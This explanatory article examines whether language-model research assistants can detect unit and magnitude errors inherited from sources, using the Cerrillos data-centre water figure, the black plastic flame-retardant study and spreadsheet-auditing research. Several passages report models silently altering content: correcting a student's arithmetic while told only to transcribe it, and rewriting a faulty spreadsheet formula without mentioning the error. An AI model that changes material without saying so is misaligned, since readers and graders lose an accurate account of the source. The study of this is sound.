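# Can Language Model Research Assistants Catch Unit and Magnitude Errors Inherited from Sources?

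## What is an inherited unit or magnitude error?

A research assistant is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to search for sources, read them and write up findings with citations. It takes most of its numbers from other people's documents, and some of those numbers are wrong. An author may have written litres instead of cubic metres, the confusion behind a widely repeated figure about water use in Chile, or may have multiplied 700 by 600 and printed 42,000 instead of 420,000. An inherited error is one that was already in a source when the assistant read it, so the assistant can publish a false number even if it copies the source perfectly.

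A figure goes through several steps before it reaches the finished text. An assistant asked to find out how much water the people of a small town use at home might find a municipal document that gives 420,000 litres a day. It converts this to 420 cubic metres to match its other figures, divides by a population of 2,000 to get 210 litres per person per day, and cites the document. If the document wrongly gives 42,000 litres, the assistant follows the same steps, gets 21 litres per person per day, and still cites the right page.

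### Quantity, unit, dimension and order of magnitude

ISO's *Quantities and units*, part of the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a quantity as a property that a number and a reference can express together, such as the length of a table or the volume of milk in a jug. The reference is usually a unit, an agreed amount of the same kind of quantity, such as the metre or the litre. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the value of a quantity as the product of the number and the unit. In one of ISO's examples, the length of a rod can be written as 5.34 m or 534 cm, so the number depends on the unit. If a number loses its unit or is given the wrong one, it therefore no longer gives the value, even if every digit is right.

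A dimension is the kind of quantity being measured, regardless of the unit. A door's height is a length whether it is given in centimetres or inches. Dimensions multiply and divide along with the quantities they describe, so area is length squared and speed is length divided by time. Dimensional analysis checks that both sides of a calculation have the same dimensions. *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits to finding faults in financial software, illustrates this with the false formula "speed = distance + time". Anyone can reject this formula without knowing the right one, because a distance cannot be added to a time.

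The same guide warns that units can still be inconsistent when the dimensions match. A car that covers 100 kilometres in two hours averages 50 kilometres an hour. "50 metres a second" has the correct dimension but is 3.6 times too high. Counts and ratios are harder to check because they have no physical dimension (metrologists assign them "dimension one"), so dimensional analysis cannot show whether a town has 2,000 inhabitants or 20,000.

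An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A 10-kilogram bicycle and a 1,000-kilogram car differ by two orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold error is an error of three orders of magnitude.

A unit error is a number attached to the wrong unit. A magnitude error is a number wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the cause. Writing litres for cubic metres is both, since a cubic metre holds 1,000 litres. Writing miles for kilometres is only a unit error, because it changes the value by a factor of 1.6. The missing zero in 42,000 is only a magnitude error, because the unit is correct.

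### Errors in the source and errors of the assistant's own

Assistants also make numerical errors of their own, and most research on their reliability is about these. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three research assistants build financial indicators, such as a company's ratio of debts to assets, from data they had to find on the web. The researchers then identified the first error in each of 300 failed answers. The assistant had retrieved the wrong data in 50.1% of them, used the wrong time window in 10.2%, converted a unit wrongly in 7.6%, and made an arithmetic mistake in only 2.7%. The test treated its reference data as correct, so these percentages don't measure how often a source itself is wrong.

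A system can read a value correctly from a source and still introduce an error when converting it. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads values off graphs in physics papers. One paper plotted the square of the wanted quantity. When the model and the program that received its output were both responsible for the conversion, they could take the square root twice or not at all. Either mistake made the result wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. The developers then had the model return the plotted values and name the quantity, and left the conversion to the program alone. The discrepancy for that paper fell to roughly 10%.

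*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents another case, in which an assistant simulated zinc levels in cells. It cited the correct normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar (a unit of concentration), but then used a baseline of 0.46 picomolar, which is 20 to 200 times too low. It reported that zinc rose 640-fold and 1,300-fold in cancer. A correct baseline would have given a rise of 6-fold to 60-fold.

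Comparing the assistant's text with its source would expose an error like the zinc baseline, but not an inherited error, because the text and source agree. *DeepFact* (2026), which classifies factual errors in reports written by research assistants, has a category called "numeric distortion" for reports that misrepresent counts, percentages or averages. An assistant that faithfully copies 42,000 has not distorted the number. To find the error, a checker needs other evidence, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of error.

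### Five kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched dimensions | "The lake holds 12 square kilometres of water" | The units: square kilometres measure area, and the sentence is about volume |
| Right dimension, wrong unit | "The household used 150 litres of water last year" (the author meant cubic metres) | Outside knowledge: one person drinks more than that in a year. Also a second source, such as the water company's records |
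| Slipped decimal point | "700 households at 600 litres a day use 42,000 litres" | The arithmetic in the text, if the author printed the factors; otherwise outside knowledge or a second source |
| Wrong scale word or table header | "The ministry spent 3 million on schools" (the author meant billion), or 56,000 copied as pounds from a table headed "in thousands" | The arithmetic, if the parts should add up to a stated total; a second source, such as the original table or the previous year's figure |
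| Wrong time period | "The plant burns 2,000 tonnes of coal a year" (the author meant a day) | The arithmetic, if the text also has a monthly or yearly total; otherwise outside knowledge or a second source |

Mismatched dimensions are the only kind of error that can be detected from the units alone, so software can check for them without any information about lakes. In the other four kinds, the sentence is well formed and the dimension is usually right.

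Strictly, a wrong time period is a wrong unit, since litres a day and litres a year both measure volume over time and differ by a factor of 365. It has its own row because writers so often leave the period out. For example, "The site uses 2 million litres" gives no period, and a later author who needs one may add the wrong one, which produces a sentence with no visible sign of the error.

Statistical offices have long experience with errors of scale. Businesses that should answer a survey in thousands of pounds sometimes answer in pounds, and enter 56,000 instead of 56. *Thousand Pound Correction in Python*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics, is a program that corrects this error. The U.S. Census Bureau found the same error in its economic surveys, where staff had keyed values in units instead of thousands. Such errors were few but large, and they were expensive to fix because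 an analyst commonly had to go back to the record. Statistics Netherlands notes that a single "thousand-error" can strongly influence a published total. It also classes these errors as systematic, meaning that many respondents make the same one. That ought to lower one's confidence in a second source, at least a little, because two authors who misread the same table header will agree and both be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

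Scale words can mislead even when nobody misreads them. NIST points out that in many countries a billion is a million million, a thousand times the American billion, so a word-for-word translation can shift a figure by three orders of magnitude. Table and graph headings can also be ambiguous. Under the heading "Temperature (10³ K)", an entry of 3.2 could mean 3,200 kelvins or a value already multiplied by a thousand. NIST recommends a form of label that allows only the first reading.

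### Repeating, correcting silently and flagging

An assistant that meets a wrong figure can repeat it, correct it silently, or flag it. If it repeats the figure, its text has 42,000 litres and cites a document that does give that number. If it corrects the figure silently, its text has 420,000 litres with the same citation. If it flags the figure, it tells the reader that the document gives 42,000 but 700 times 600 is 420,000.

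Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, use a finer scale for a related problem, false statements in users' questions. A model scores lowest if it accepts and reinforces the falsehood, and next lowest if it ignores the falsehood and answers wrongly. Contradictory replies and partial corrections score higher. A model gets the top score if it names the error, refutes it and then answers correctly. The scale has no score for silent correction, in which a model answers correctly without mentioning the falsehood.

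Silently correcting an error may save a busy reader time, but the assistant may choose the wrong repair. If a source states that 700 × 600 = 42,000, the product may be wrong and should be 420,000, or the 600 may be a slip for 60. The arithmetic alone can't settle which number is wrong. A reader who sees only 420,000 doesn't know that the assistant made a choice, and one who follows the citation finds a different number and can't tell whether the document or the assistant is wrong. The reader also loses a reason to distrust the document's other figures.

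Models sometimes correct errors without being asked. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini was asked only to transcribe a page on which a student had written 3 + 2 = 6, but it removed the mistake in one of three attempts. A grader using that transcript would have marked work the student never did. After the researchers added an instruction not to correct errors, the model stopped doing this in repeated runs of the example.

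*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) studied the tendency on a larger scale, with 15 text-reading systems and 1,455 pages with some words deliberately altered. A model shown "prbolem" will often return "problem". Of the mistakes that olmOCR, a specialised model, made on English words with scrambled letters, 58.6% restored the original spelling. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share was zero. Models may well treat numbers differently from words, because a misspelling is visible in the word itself, whereas 42,000 is as well formed as 420,000 and only the context could prompt a model to change it.

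An assistant needs to distinguish what is written in a source from whether it is correct. *DiploMat* (2026), a test built on handwritten sums, asks a model separately what number the student wrote and whether it is correct. The ONS program also keeps the two apart. In its worked example, a business reports 50,000,000 after 60,000 in the previous period. The ratio is about 833, which falls between the user's limits of 350 and 1,350, so the program divides by 1,000 and marks the record with a C for "correction applied". It also divides the other amounts of money on the form by 1,000 without checking them, on the assumption that whoever misread one question misread them all. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, but the output lists the original value of each of those amounts beside the new one, so a statistician can undo the change.

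### Recall, precision and false alarms

Researchers use two percentages, recall and precision, to describe how well a checker finds errors. Suppose a document contains 200 figures, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 16 figures, of which eight are wrong and eight are correct. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, here 8 out of 16, or 50%. The eight flags on correct figures are false alarms.

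It is easy to raise either recall or precision by letting the other fall. A checker that flagged all 200 figures would have 100% recall and 5% precision.

Precision also depends on how many errors the document contains. The checker in the example left 182 of the 190 correct figures (about 96%) unflagged, but half of its flags were still false because correct figures outnumbered wrong ones by 19 to 1. At the same rates, in a document with 2 wrong figures among 200, it would find 1.6 errors on average and raise about 8 false alarms. Its recall would still be 80%, but only about one flag in six would mark an actual error.

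Recall is harder to measure when an assistant corrects errors without flagging them. An experimenter who counts flags will score such a correction as a miss, while one who checks the final number against the true value will score it as a success, so the two could publish different recall rates for the same assistant.

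## How does a wrong figure pass from a source into later work?

Two recent cases, one about water in Chile and one about black plastic kitchen utensils, are documented well enough to trace a wrong number from its source to its readers. In the first, a journalist suspected the error before publication but printed the figure anyway. In the second, a paper passed peer review and made headlines even though one multiplication would have given the correct figure.

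### The water use of Cerrillos

*Empire of AI*, a May 2025 book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, describes a campaign against a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. Hao wrote that the centre "could use more than one thousand times the amount of water" that the whole population consumed in a year. According to her endnote, Google's environmental filing put the centre's use at 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year, and the municipal water utility, SMAPA, reported residential use of 5,097,946 litres for 2019. Dividing the first annual figure by the second gives 1,045.

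The division is correct, but the utility's figure was in cubic metres.

| | As first printed | With the correct unit |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' use in 2019 | 5,097,946 litres | 5,097,946,720 litres |
| Per resident per year | 58 litres | about 57,900 litres |
| Per resident per day | 0.16 litres | 159 litres |
| Data centre, 169 litres a second all year | 5,329,584,000 litres | 5,329,584,000 litres |
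| Data centre's use divided by residents' use | 1,045 | 1.045 |

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), published about six months after the book, Andy Masley, a blogger who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, did the calculation in the third row. He rounded the result to 0.2 litres a day and pointed out that adults need to drink at least two litres to stay alive.

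Hao took the figure from SMAPA's reply to a freedom of information request, but she and Masley describe that reply differently. In her correction of 17 December 2025, Hao (2025) wrote that the document gave its figures in "litros de agua" when they were in cubic metres. Masley, who got a copy from her, said that the numbers had no units. Both descriptions may be accurate. In the translation Hao posted, the word "liters" appears in the original request, which SMAPA had copied into its reply, while the table underneath gives only "amounts". SMAPA may have filled in the table in cubic metres, the unit it normally uses. If so, the reply did not put a wrong unit beside the number, and readers took "liters" from the request.

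The table contained one faint clue, the decimals in its 2019 figure of 5,097,946.72. If the unit were litres, the utility would have known a municipality's yearly consumption to the nearest 10 millilitres. Hao's endnote dropped the decimals. Comparing the figure with the previous year's, the method the ONS uses to correct thousand-pound errors, would not have revealed the mistake, because the 2018 figure was in the same unit and the ratio between the years is a normal-looking 1.04.

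### A doubt that nobody resolved

Hao had suspected the unit before she published. In an exchange with Masley in the comments under his post, she explained that the numbers "initially seemed strange" to her, so she had asked her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, to find out whether SMAPA had given cubic metres instead of litres. That was the right question, but SMAPA never replied. The two then turned to Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the numbers, and Hao "proceeded with the number as written".

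She didn't say what these people had checked the figures against. If they knew the numbers from the same document, they could confirm only that she had copied it correctly. Four fact-checkers also compared the draft's details with documents and sources, which would have shown that the endnote and the document agreed.

The doubt could be settled without SMAPA, because cubic metres is the only unit in ordinary use that fits the other evidence. Dividing by the population rules out litres. Masley also found a local government document that put the whole water system's consumption in 2019 at 54,148,639 cubic metres. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of the system's demand, or roughly 5.4 million cubic metres, which is close to the disputed number. The corrected figure of 159 litres per person per day is also near the Chilean average of 170 to 180 that Masley cited.

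Meanwhile, Hao had repeated the thousandfold comparison in an interview with Tech Policy Press, and the book had received about 1,000 Amazon reviews and recommendations from several major newspapers and magazines. Masley believed he was the first to notice the error. After his post, Hao and her collaborator investigated again and confirmed the error. Hao took full responsibility and sent her publisher a new sentence saying that the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley added a note to his post commending her for the correction.

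### The permitted maximum and the likely use

The new ratio of 1.045 still assumes 169 litres a second. The two continue to disagree about that number, though neither disputes that it is a maximum. The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that heard a resident's challenge to the project, called it a "caudal máximo", or maximum flow. The developer had based a 30-year model of groundwater levels on it. According to Ríos Ríos (2020), a regional director of Chile's water authority, the developer had rights to 228 litres a second across three wells, of which the project proposed to use 169.

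Masley argues that a permitted maximum is a poor guide to normal use. Companies apply for enough water to cover the hottest days with every server running, and they have a reason to request extra because asking for more later is harder. He compares Cerrillos with Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had the same permitted maximum and used about 20% of it over a year.

Hao gives two reasons for not discounting the figure. First, the centre was only a proposal, and researchers don't agree on what discount to apply, so any choice would be speculation. Second, the permitted amount can increase. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the authorised water consumption of its three existing data centres there by 48%. She therefore prefers to use the number Google gave the authorities and say that the centre "could use" that much.

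"Could use" fairly describes what the plan allowed, but the centre would use more water than the residents only if it averaged more than about 96% of its maximum flow all year. At 20%, it would use about a fifth as much as they do. According to WIRED, the Google data centre that uses the most water, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024. At its maximum of 169 litres a second, Cerrillos would have consumed almost 3.9 million, so a full year at that rate looks unlikely. But Masley's 20% comes from a single location, and he acknowledges that he found no figure for the expected use in Cerrillos.

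A regulator deciding whether to allow a project needs the maximum figure, because it shows the most water the project could take. The court held that the assessment should have considered the project under the least favourable conditions, including climate change, because the aquifer was so vulnerable. A reader picturing the centre's effect on the town probably wants to know how much it would take in a normal year.

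Masley's estimate has a numerical error of its own. He converts one million gallons a day into 3,800,000 litres a day, and then into 1,767,000,000 litres a year, but 3,800,000 × 365 is 1,387,000,000. The error doesn't change his conclusion that the centre would use about 3% of what the municipal system supplies, because both annual figures give a share that rounds to 3%.

In February 2022 the developer told the authorities that it wanted to replace the planned cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, which would have ended the use of groundwater. The filing was not binding, so the court still assessed the original plan, and it annulled part of the permit on 26 February 2024, according to a timeline of the case in *Gobernanza y paradigma de los data centers* (Montes Cáceres, 2024). Google then withdrew the project and announced a new design with air cooling. In October 2026, *Google cambia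 agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) repeated the figure of 169 litres a second correctly, but gave it as the amount that the centre would use and left out that it was a maximum.

### How others retold the correction

The correction also changed as it spread. *Getting to the Truth about AI Water Use* (2026), a post on an engineering ethics blog, says that the original data was "stated in cubic meters, not liters", that someone on Hao's staff misread it, and that Hao confirmed this. Hao did not confirm it; she said that the document had the wrong unit and that she relied on it. The blog's version is closer to Masley's first guess, made before he had seen the document, that Hao had somehow recorded cubic metres as litres. The difference matters because the fact-checkers could have caught such a misreading by comparing the book with the document.

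WIRED called the cause "a unit misunderstanding", which fits either account. Perfecting Equilibrium's *US Data centers use less water annually than 2 Days of Americans* quotes a more cautious correction from Hao, in which she says "it's likely that the figures are in cubic meters". That wording probably comes from a thread she posted in November 2025, before her December statement that the error was confirmed. A research assistant that retrieved only this newsletter, published in July 2026, could report the error as probable even though Hao had called it confirmed seven months earlier.

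Hao's December statement also omits her earlier suspicion and the unanswered question to SMAPA, though she accepts as fair the criticism that she would have avoided the error if she had "sense-checked the document's numbers". Anyone who reads only the statement will conclude that nobody had noticed a problem. The comments under Masley's post show that someone had, and that the book didn't mention the doubt. If she had said in the endnote that the unit was unconfirmed, a reader could have taken up the question six months earlier.

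### The black plastic study

In October 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Chemosphere* published a study of black plastic household products by researchers at Toxic-Free Future, an advocacy group. They were looking for flame retardants, which manufacturers add to the casings of televisions and other electronics, and which can end up in kitchenware through recycling. The statistician Gelman (2024) describes what happened next in *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen utensils*, drawing on an article by Joseph Brean in the *National Post*.

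The researchers estimated that contaminated utensils could give a person a median of 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60-kilogram adult, they gave the limit as 42,000 nanograms a day and wrote that the estimated intake "would approach" it. The correct limit is 7,000 × 60, or 420,000 nanograms a day, so the estimated intake was about 8% of the reference dose rather than 83%.

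Neither the authors nor the journal's reviewers caught the mistake. Gelman finds the reviewers' lapse understandable, "with all those zeros floating around", but the authors' less so. He suspects that they didn't recheck the number because it fitted their story so well. Joe Schwarcz, the director of McGill University's Office for Science and Society, who spotted the mistake, remarked that micrograms would have been a more usual unit. In micrograms the calculation is 7 × 60, and a wrong answer of 42 would have been much harder to overlook.

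The press took up the study enthusiastically. The *San Francisco Chronicle* wrote, "Yes, throw out your black spatula," and Salon told readers that their favourite spatula could kill them. When Brean asked about the error, the lead author, Megan Liu, called it a "typo" and said the team had sent the journal a correction. She added that the error "does not impact our results", that flame retardant levels were still of high concern, and that the recommendations remained the same. The journal later published the correction, which puts the estimated intake an order of magnitude below the reference dose. The episode inspired projects that use language models to look for errors in published papers.

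Liu's reply is partly right. The laboratory measurements didn't depend on the multiplication, and neither did the finding that flame retardants from old electronics were ending up in kitchen utensils. Someone who wants to avoid these chemicals in any amount can still throw the spatula away. But Gelman argues that if the authors had first reported 8% and then discovered that the true figure was 80%, they would surely have called the change serious, so the opposite change must be equally serious. He concludes that the advice to individuals might stand but the advice to policymakers should not, because the urgency of a problem depends on its size.

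### What a reader could still check

The plastics paper included all three numbers in its calculation, so a reader with a calculator could have found the error without knowing any toxicology. Redoing the division in Hao's endnote would not have revealed the error there, because the quotient was right and both quantities were supposedly in litres of water per year. To find that error, a reader needed an outside fact, such as how much water a person drinks.

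The book contained one other clue to the error. Later in the same chapter, Hao describes a proposed data centre in Uruguay that would use two million gallons of water a day, as much as 55,000 people. That is about 138 litres per person, compared with 0.16 in Cerrillos. A commenter under Masley's post noticed that the two comparisons seemed inconsistent, but to see this in the book, a reader had to compare passages several pages apart and convert gallons into litres.

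Both claims became harder to check as they moved away from the original calculation. In the book, "more than one thousand times" is on page 288 and the numbers behind it are on page 454. The interview left those numbers out. A ratio has no unit that could look wrong, so a listener could only ask whether any building could plausibly use that much water. The headlines about spatulas also left out the 7,000, the 60 and the 42,000. A research assistant that starts from an interview or a news story has to go back to the original before it can check any arithmetic. For Cerrillos, even the original would have repeated the wrong unit or given none.

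### Misquotation and the spinach legend

Most measurements of how often scholars misreport their sources come from medicine, where researchers sample citations, read the cited works and judge whether they support the claims. Jergas and Baethge pooled such studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015) and found errors in 25.4% of quotations ("quotation" here covers any claim with a reference, not just words in quotation marks). They found major errors in 11.9% of quotations, for instance because the cited work didn't support the claim at all. Their larger 2025 review, which covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, found lower rates, 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones, but no significant improvement over time.

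These rates cover claims of every kind, so they don't measure how often scholars miscopy numbers. They also leave out inherited errors, since a faithful citation of a wrong source counts as accurate. The share of cited claims that are false must therefore be higher than the share that misrepresent their sources, assuming misquotations rarely correct an error by accident.

A well-known story about a magnitude error is itself an example of bad citation. According to the story, an early analysis of spinach put the decimal point in the wrong place and gave the vegetable ten times its true iron content. In *Academic urban legends* (2014), Ole Bjørn Rekdal traced the story through the scholarly literature to a humorous article that the physician Terence Hamblin published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981, which gave no reference for the claim. The criminologist Mike Sutton had already asked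 Hamblin for his source. Hamblin couldn't provide one, and Sutton found no evidence that anyone had misplaced the decimal point.

Some writers who repeated the story used it to warn their colleagues about careless citation, one of them in an article about how inadequate citation spreads false data. They had apparently not looked for the original analysis, perhaps because a report of an error sounds as if someone has already done the checking. A research assistant could repeat a false alarm in the same way, by attributing an old iron measurement to a misplaced decimal point and citing a respectable journal article in support.

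## How well do people find errors in numbers?

Fact-checkers of Hao's book and reviewers of the plastics paper each missed an error that changed the conclusion. Research on spreadsheets suggests that such misses are common. Spreadsheets suit experiments on checking because a researcher can plant a known number of errors, ask people to look for them and count how many they find.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

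Raymond Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reviews 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people working alone built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Programmers do about as well, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of inspected code. Panko puts the usual error rate for writing, calculating and programming at 1% to 5% of actions.

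Even if the error rate is only 1% per cell, a large spreadsheet is likely to contain an error. If each of n cells is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 100 cells, that is 63% if p is 1% and 98% if p is 3.9%, Panko's average. Real errors aren't quite independent, since someone who misunderstands a task may get several cells wrong for the same reason. These figures are therefore probably somewhat high, but not far off. *What We Know; What We Think*, an earlier review (2008) of experiments with about a thousand people, found errors in 51% of the spreadsheets, most of which had only 25 to 50 cells. For sheets of that size, the formula gives between 22% and 64% at error rates of 1% to 2%.

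Spreadsheets in real use are no better. Panko counts 85 that were audited, mostly by commercial firms, for several days each, and the auditors found errors in 94% of them. A company is more likely to pay for such an audit if the spreadsheet is important or already under suspicion, so the share among all spreadsheets may be lower. But the auditors will have missed some errors too.

### Searching for planted errors

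People are much worse at finding wrong spreadsheet cells than at filling in cells correctly. Panko reports that in nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the errors.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. The sheet had only about 20 different formulas, but the students took about 45 minutes to inspect it, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a later paper on spreadsheet controls. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. However, the groups found only errors that at least one member had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

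If the three students in a group had missed errors independently, all three would have missed only 0.37³, or 5%, and the group would have found 95%. They found 83% because they tended to miss the same errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) reports a similar result for students who worked alone. Individually, they corrected 58% of the errors. The combined results of every possible trio averaged 81%, compared with the 93% expected if misses were independent. A second or third checker therefore adds less than they would if people missed errors independently, which also matters for the double checks that nurses and pharmacists make.

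Researchers disagree about whether experience helps. Participants in a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues found 56% of the errors. Accountants did slightly better than business students, but *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) notes that experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. Bishop and McDaid planted 42 errors and found a larger difference, with 13 professionals correcting 72% of them and 34 students correcting 58%. They point out that Galletta's participants had rated their own expertise. Across both of Bishop and McDaid's groups, people who inspected a larger share of the cells tended to correct more errors, and that share accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number corrected.

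People also tend to find the kinds of errors they are looking for. Howe and Simkin told 228 students that a spreadsheet might contain spelling mistakes, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Bishop and McDaid adapted that spreadsheet but gave no such hint, and their students corrected 11% of the clerical errors and their professionals 17%. Most of the professionals considered these errors irrelevant.

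Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided the problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students found 56% of these, about the same as in experiments with planted errors. Two automatic checkers did far worse, with five useful flags in 970 opportunities. (They looked for suspicious formulas; other software tries to infer the units of cells.)

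Inspectors usually think they have done better than this. Panko's 60 students were overconfident when they worked alone, and he reported in his 2016 review that every study of the question had found overconfidence. He thinks this happens because people remember the errors they fix but have no way of knowing how many remain.

### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

Panko and Halverson divided spreadsheet errors into three kinds. A mechanical error is a slip in carrying out a correct plan, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. A logic error is a wrong formula or a mistaken idea about the subject. An omission leaves out something the calculation needs. In one of their experiments, 45% of errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions.

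Unit and magnitude errors can be mechanical errors (typing 42,000 for 420,000), logic errors (believing that a table in cubic metres is in litres) or omissions (forgetting to multiply by 1,000). Another experiment asked people to work out the cost of building a wall with a crew of two working three eight-hour days, which comes to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Omissions made up 53% of the errors, nearly all because someone had left out one of these factors. A person who forgot the eight would get 6, the number of working days, and might then pay the crew for 6 hours.

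How easily someone else can find an error depends partly on its cause. Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors found 69% of the errors that people had made in carrying out a plan, but only 48% of those in the plan itself. A wrong plan often leaves nothing odd on the spreadsheet. A figure copied under the wrong unit often looks normal too, because the person who entered it did what they meant to do.

Mistyped data can be hard to spot too. Aurigemma and Panko report a study in which Anderson gave 65 people a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. The participants had used spreadsheets for an average of nearly seven years, and they found an average of 37% of the errors. Only 32% of the participants noticed a typing error in the data, and none of 11 auditing programs flagged it.

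One formula in Bishop and McDaid's sheet contained a tenfold error. It tested whether a cost exceeded 7,000, although instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only five of the 13 professionals (38%) corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. With so few professionals, the difference may be due to chance, but their low rate is still striking because the right number was on the same sheet. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell twice, and none corrected it on the second visit. The researchers suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't examine the number.

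People who find an error don't always fix it correctly. One formula referred to the wrong cell and also multiplied by four unnecessarily. Of the professionals, 38% fixed it and 46% noticed that something was wrong but replaced it with another wrong formula, usually because they had seen only one of the two faults.

### Millions and billions

Readers may be especially likely to miss a thousandfold error if they have a poor sense of how far apart a million and a billion are. In two experiments from 2013, Landy and colleagues asked adults to mark large numbers on a line. If a line one metre long runs from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs about one millimetre from the left end. According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about half the participants placed numbers fairly well, but about 35% put a million near the middle, where 500 million belongs. They spaced the other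 numbers evenly on either side of it, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were equal steps.

People who think this way can still see that 30 million is ten times 3 million. But "3 million" and "3 billion" have the same digit and seem to them only one step apart. This may be why a wrong scale word attracts so little attention, though the experiments didn't test that directly, since participants placed numbers on a line and did not look for errors. The samples were also fairly small. Even a reader who places both numbers correctly needs to know roughly what a ministry spends on schools to suspect that either figure is wrong.

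### Language models as spreadsheet auditors

Several researchers have given language models similar tasks. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) tested 20 models, once each, on a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and ChatGPT-4o mini found two. The models found about eight on average (67%), which is close to the human average, although people had worked on different sheets. The more advanced models were good at spotting wrong formulas, but many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. Thorne concludes that models are likely to overlook such errors unless the prompt specifically asks them to check for outlying values.

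A second, harder sheet used formulas to classify triangles and contained four planted errors. A model could earn one point for detecting each error and one for fixing it, and the best model scored three out of eight. Six models removed one of the errors by rewriting a formula but never pointed it out, so a user would not have learned that the old formula was wrong.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used much larger workbooks, built from real financial data. Those in its 100 debugging tasks averaged 21 sheets. Finance professionals planted errors of ten kinds, and the instructions didn't identify or locate them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, restored about 50% of the cells that needed changing, but it got the whole workbook right in only 12 tasks. One of the ten kinds was "unit mismatch", in which a calculation combines incompatible units and produces a result on the wrong scale. Opus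 4.6 restored 45.0% of the cells affected by these errors, GPT-5.2 31.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.9%.

These percentages do not measure recall, because one error can affect many cells and a model that notices an error may still repair it wrongly. Opus 4.6 failed most often because it had inspected too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells. Bishop and McDaid's participants had similar difficulties. All eight models are older than the best ones available now, so the scores may well understate what a current model can do.

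Finding errors is easier for models when they can compare a figure with other records. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) combined real financial tables with artificial transaction data and planted errors. The models identified errors effectively when they also had historical data, but they struggled to explain the errors fully and connect them to the relevant accounting standards.

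### From spreadsheets to prose

Panko's range of 1% to 5% covers writing and calculating, so it is a reasonable first guess for how often people get a number wrong in a draft. It is less useful for published prose, which editors and reviewers may have corrected. An error in a spreadsheet cell can also make every total that depends on it wrong, while a wrong figure in an article often affects only its own sentence until another writer uses it in a calculation.

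Ordinary readers probably catch fewer errors than the participants in these experiments did. The participants knew they were looking for errors, could usually see the formulas and often spent half an hour or more on a small sheet. Someone reading a book sees a result, often without the numbers behind it, and has little reason to check it. Only about a third of Anderson's inspectors found a wrong number typed in as data, which is the closest spreadsheet equivalent to an inherited error.

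One advantage of prose is that a sentence often explains what a number means. "More than one thousand times" the water used by a whole town is easier to question than 5,097,946 in a cell. Very large errors may also stand out more than most of the planted ones. Hao found the Cerrillos figure strange, but the error still wasn't discovered for about six months.

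## Which errors can a check of units find?

People take a long time to inspect even a small spreadsheet, and they still miss many errors. A program can check the units of thousands of formulas in seconds, applying the same rules to each. But this check finds an error only if two units disagree, and many inherited errors leave the units consistent.

### How the check works

The program stores each quantity as a value, a scale factor and a list of exponents. The exponents record the dimension. Speed, for example, has an exponent of 1 for length, −1 for time and 0 for everything else. The scale factor is the size of the unit relative to a reference unit. If the metre is the reference for length, a centimetre has a factor of 0.01 and a foot has a factor of 0.3048. *Automatic detection of dimension errors in spreadsheets* (Chambers and Erwig, 2009) describes a checker that works this way.

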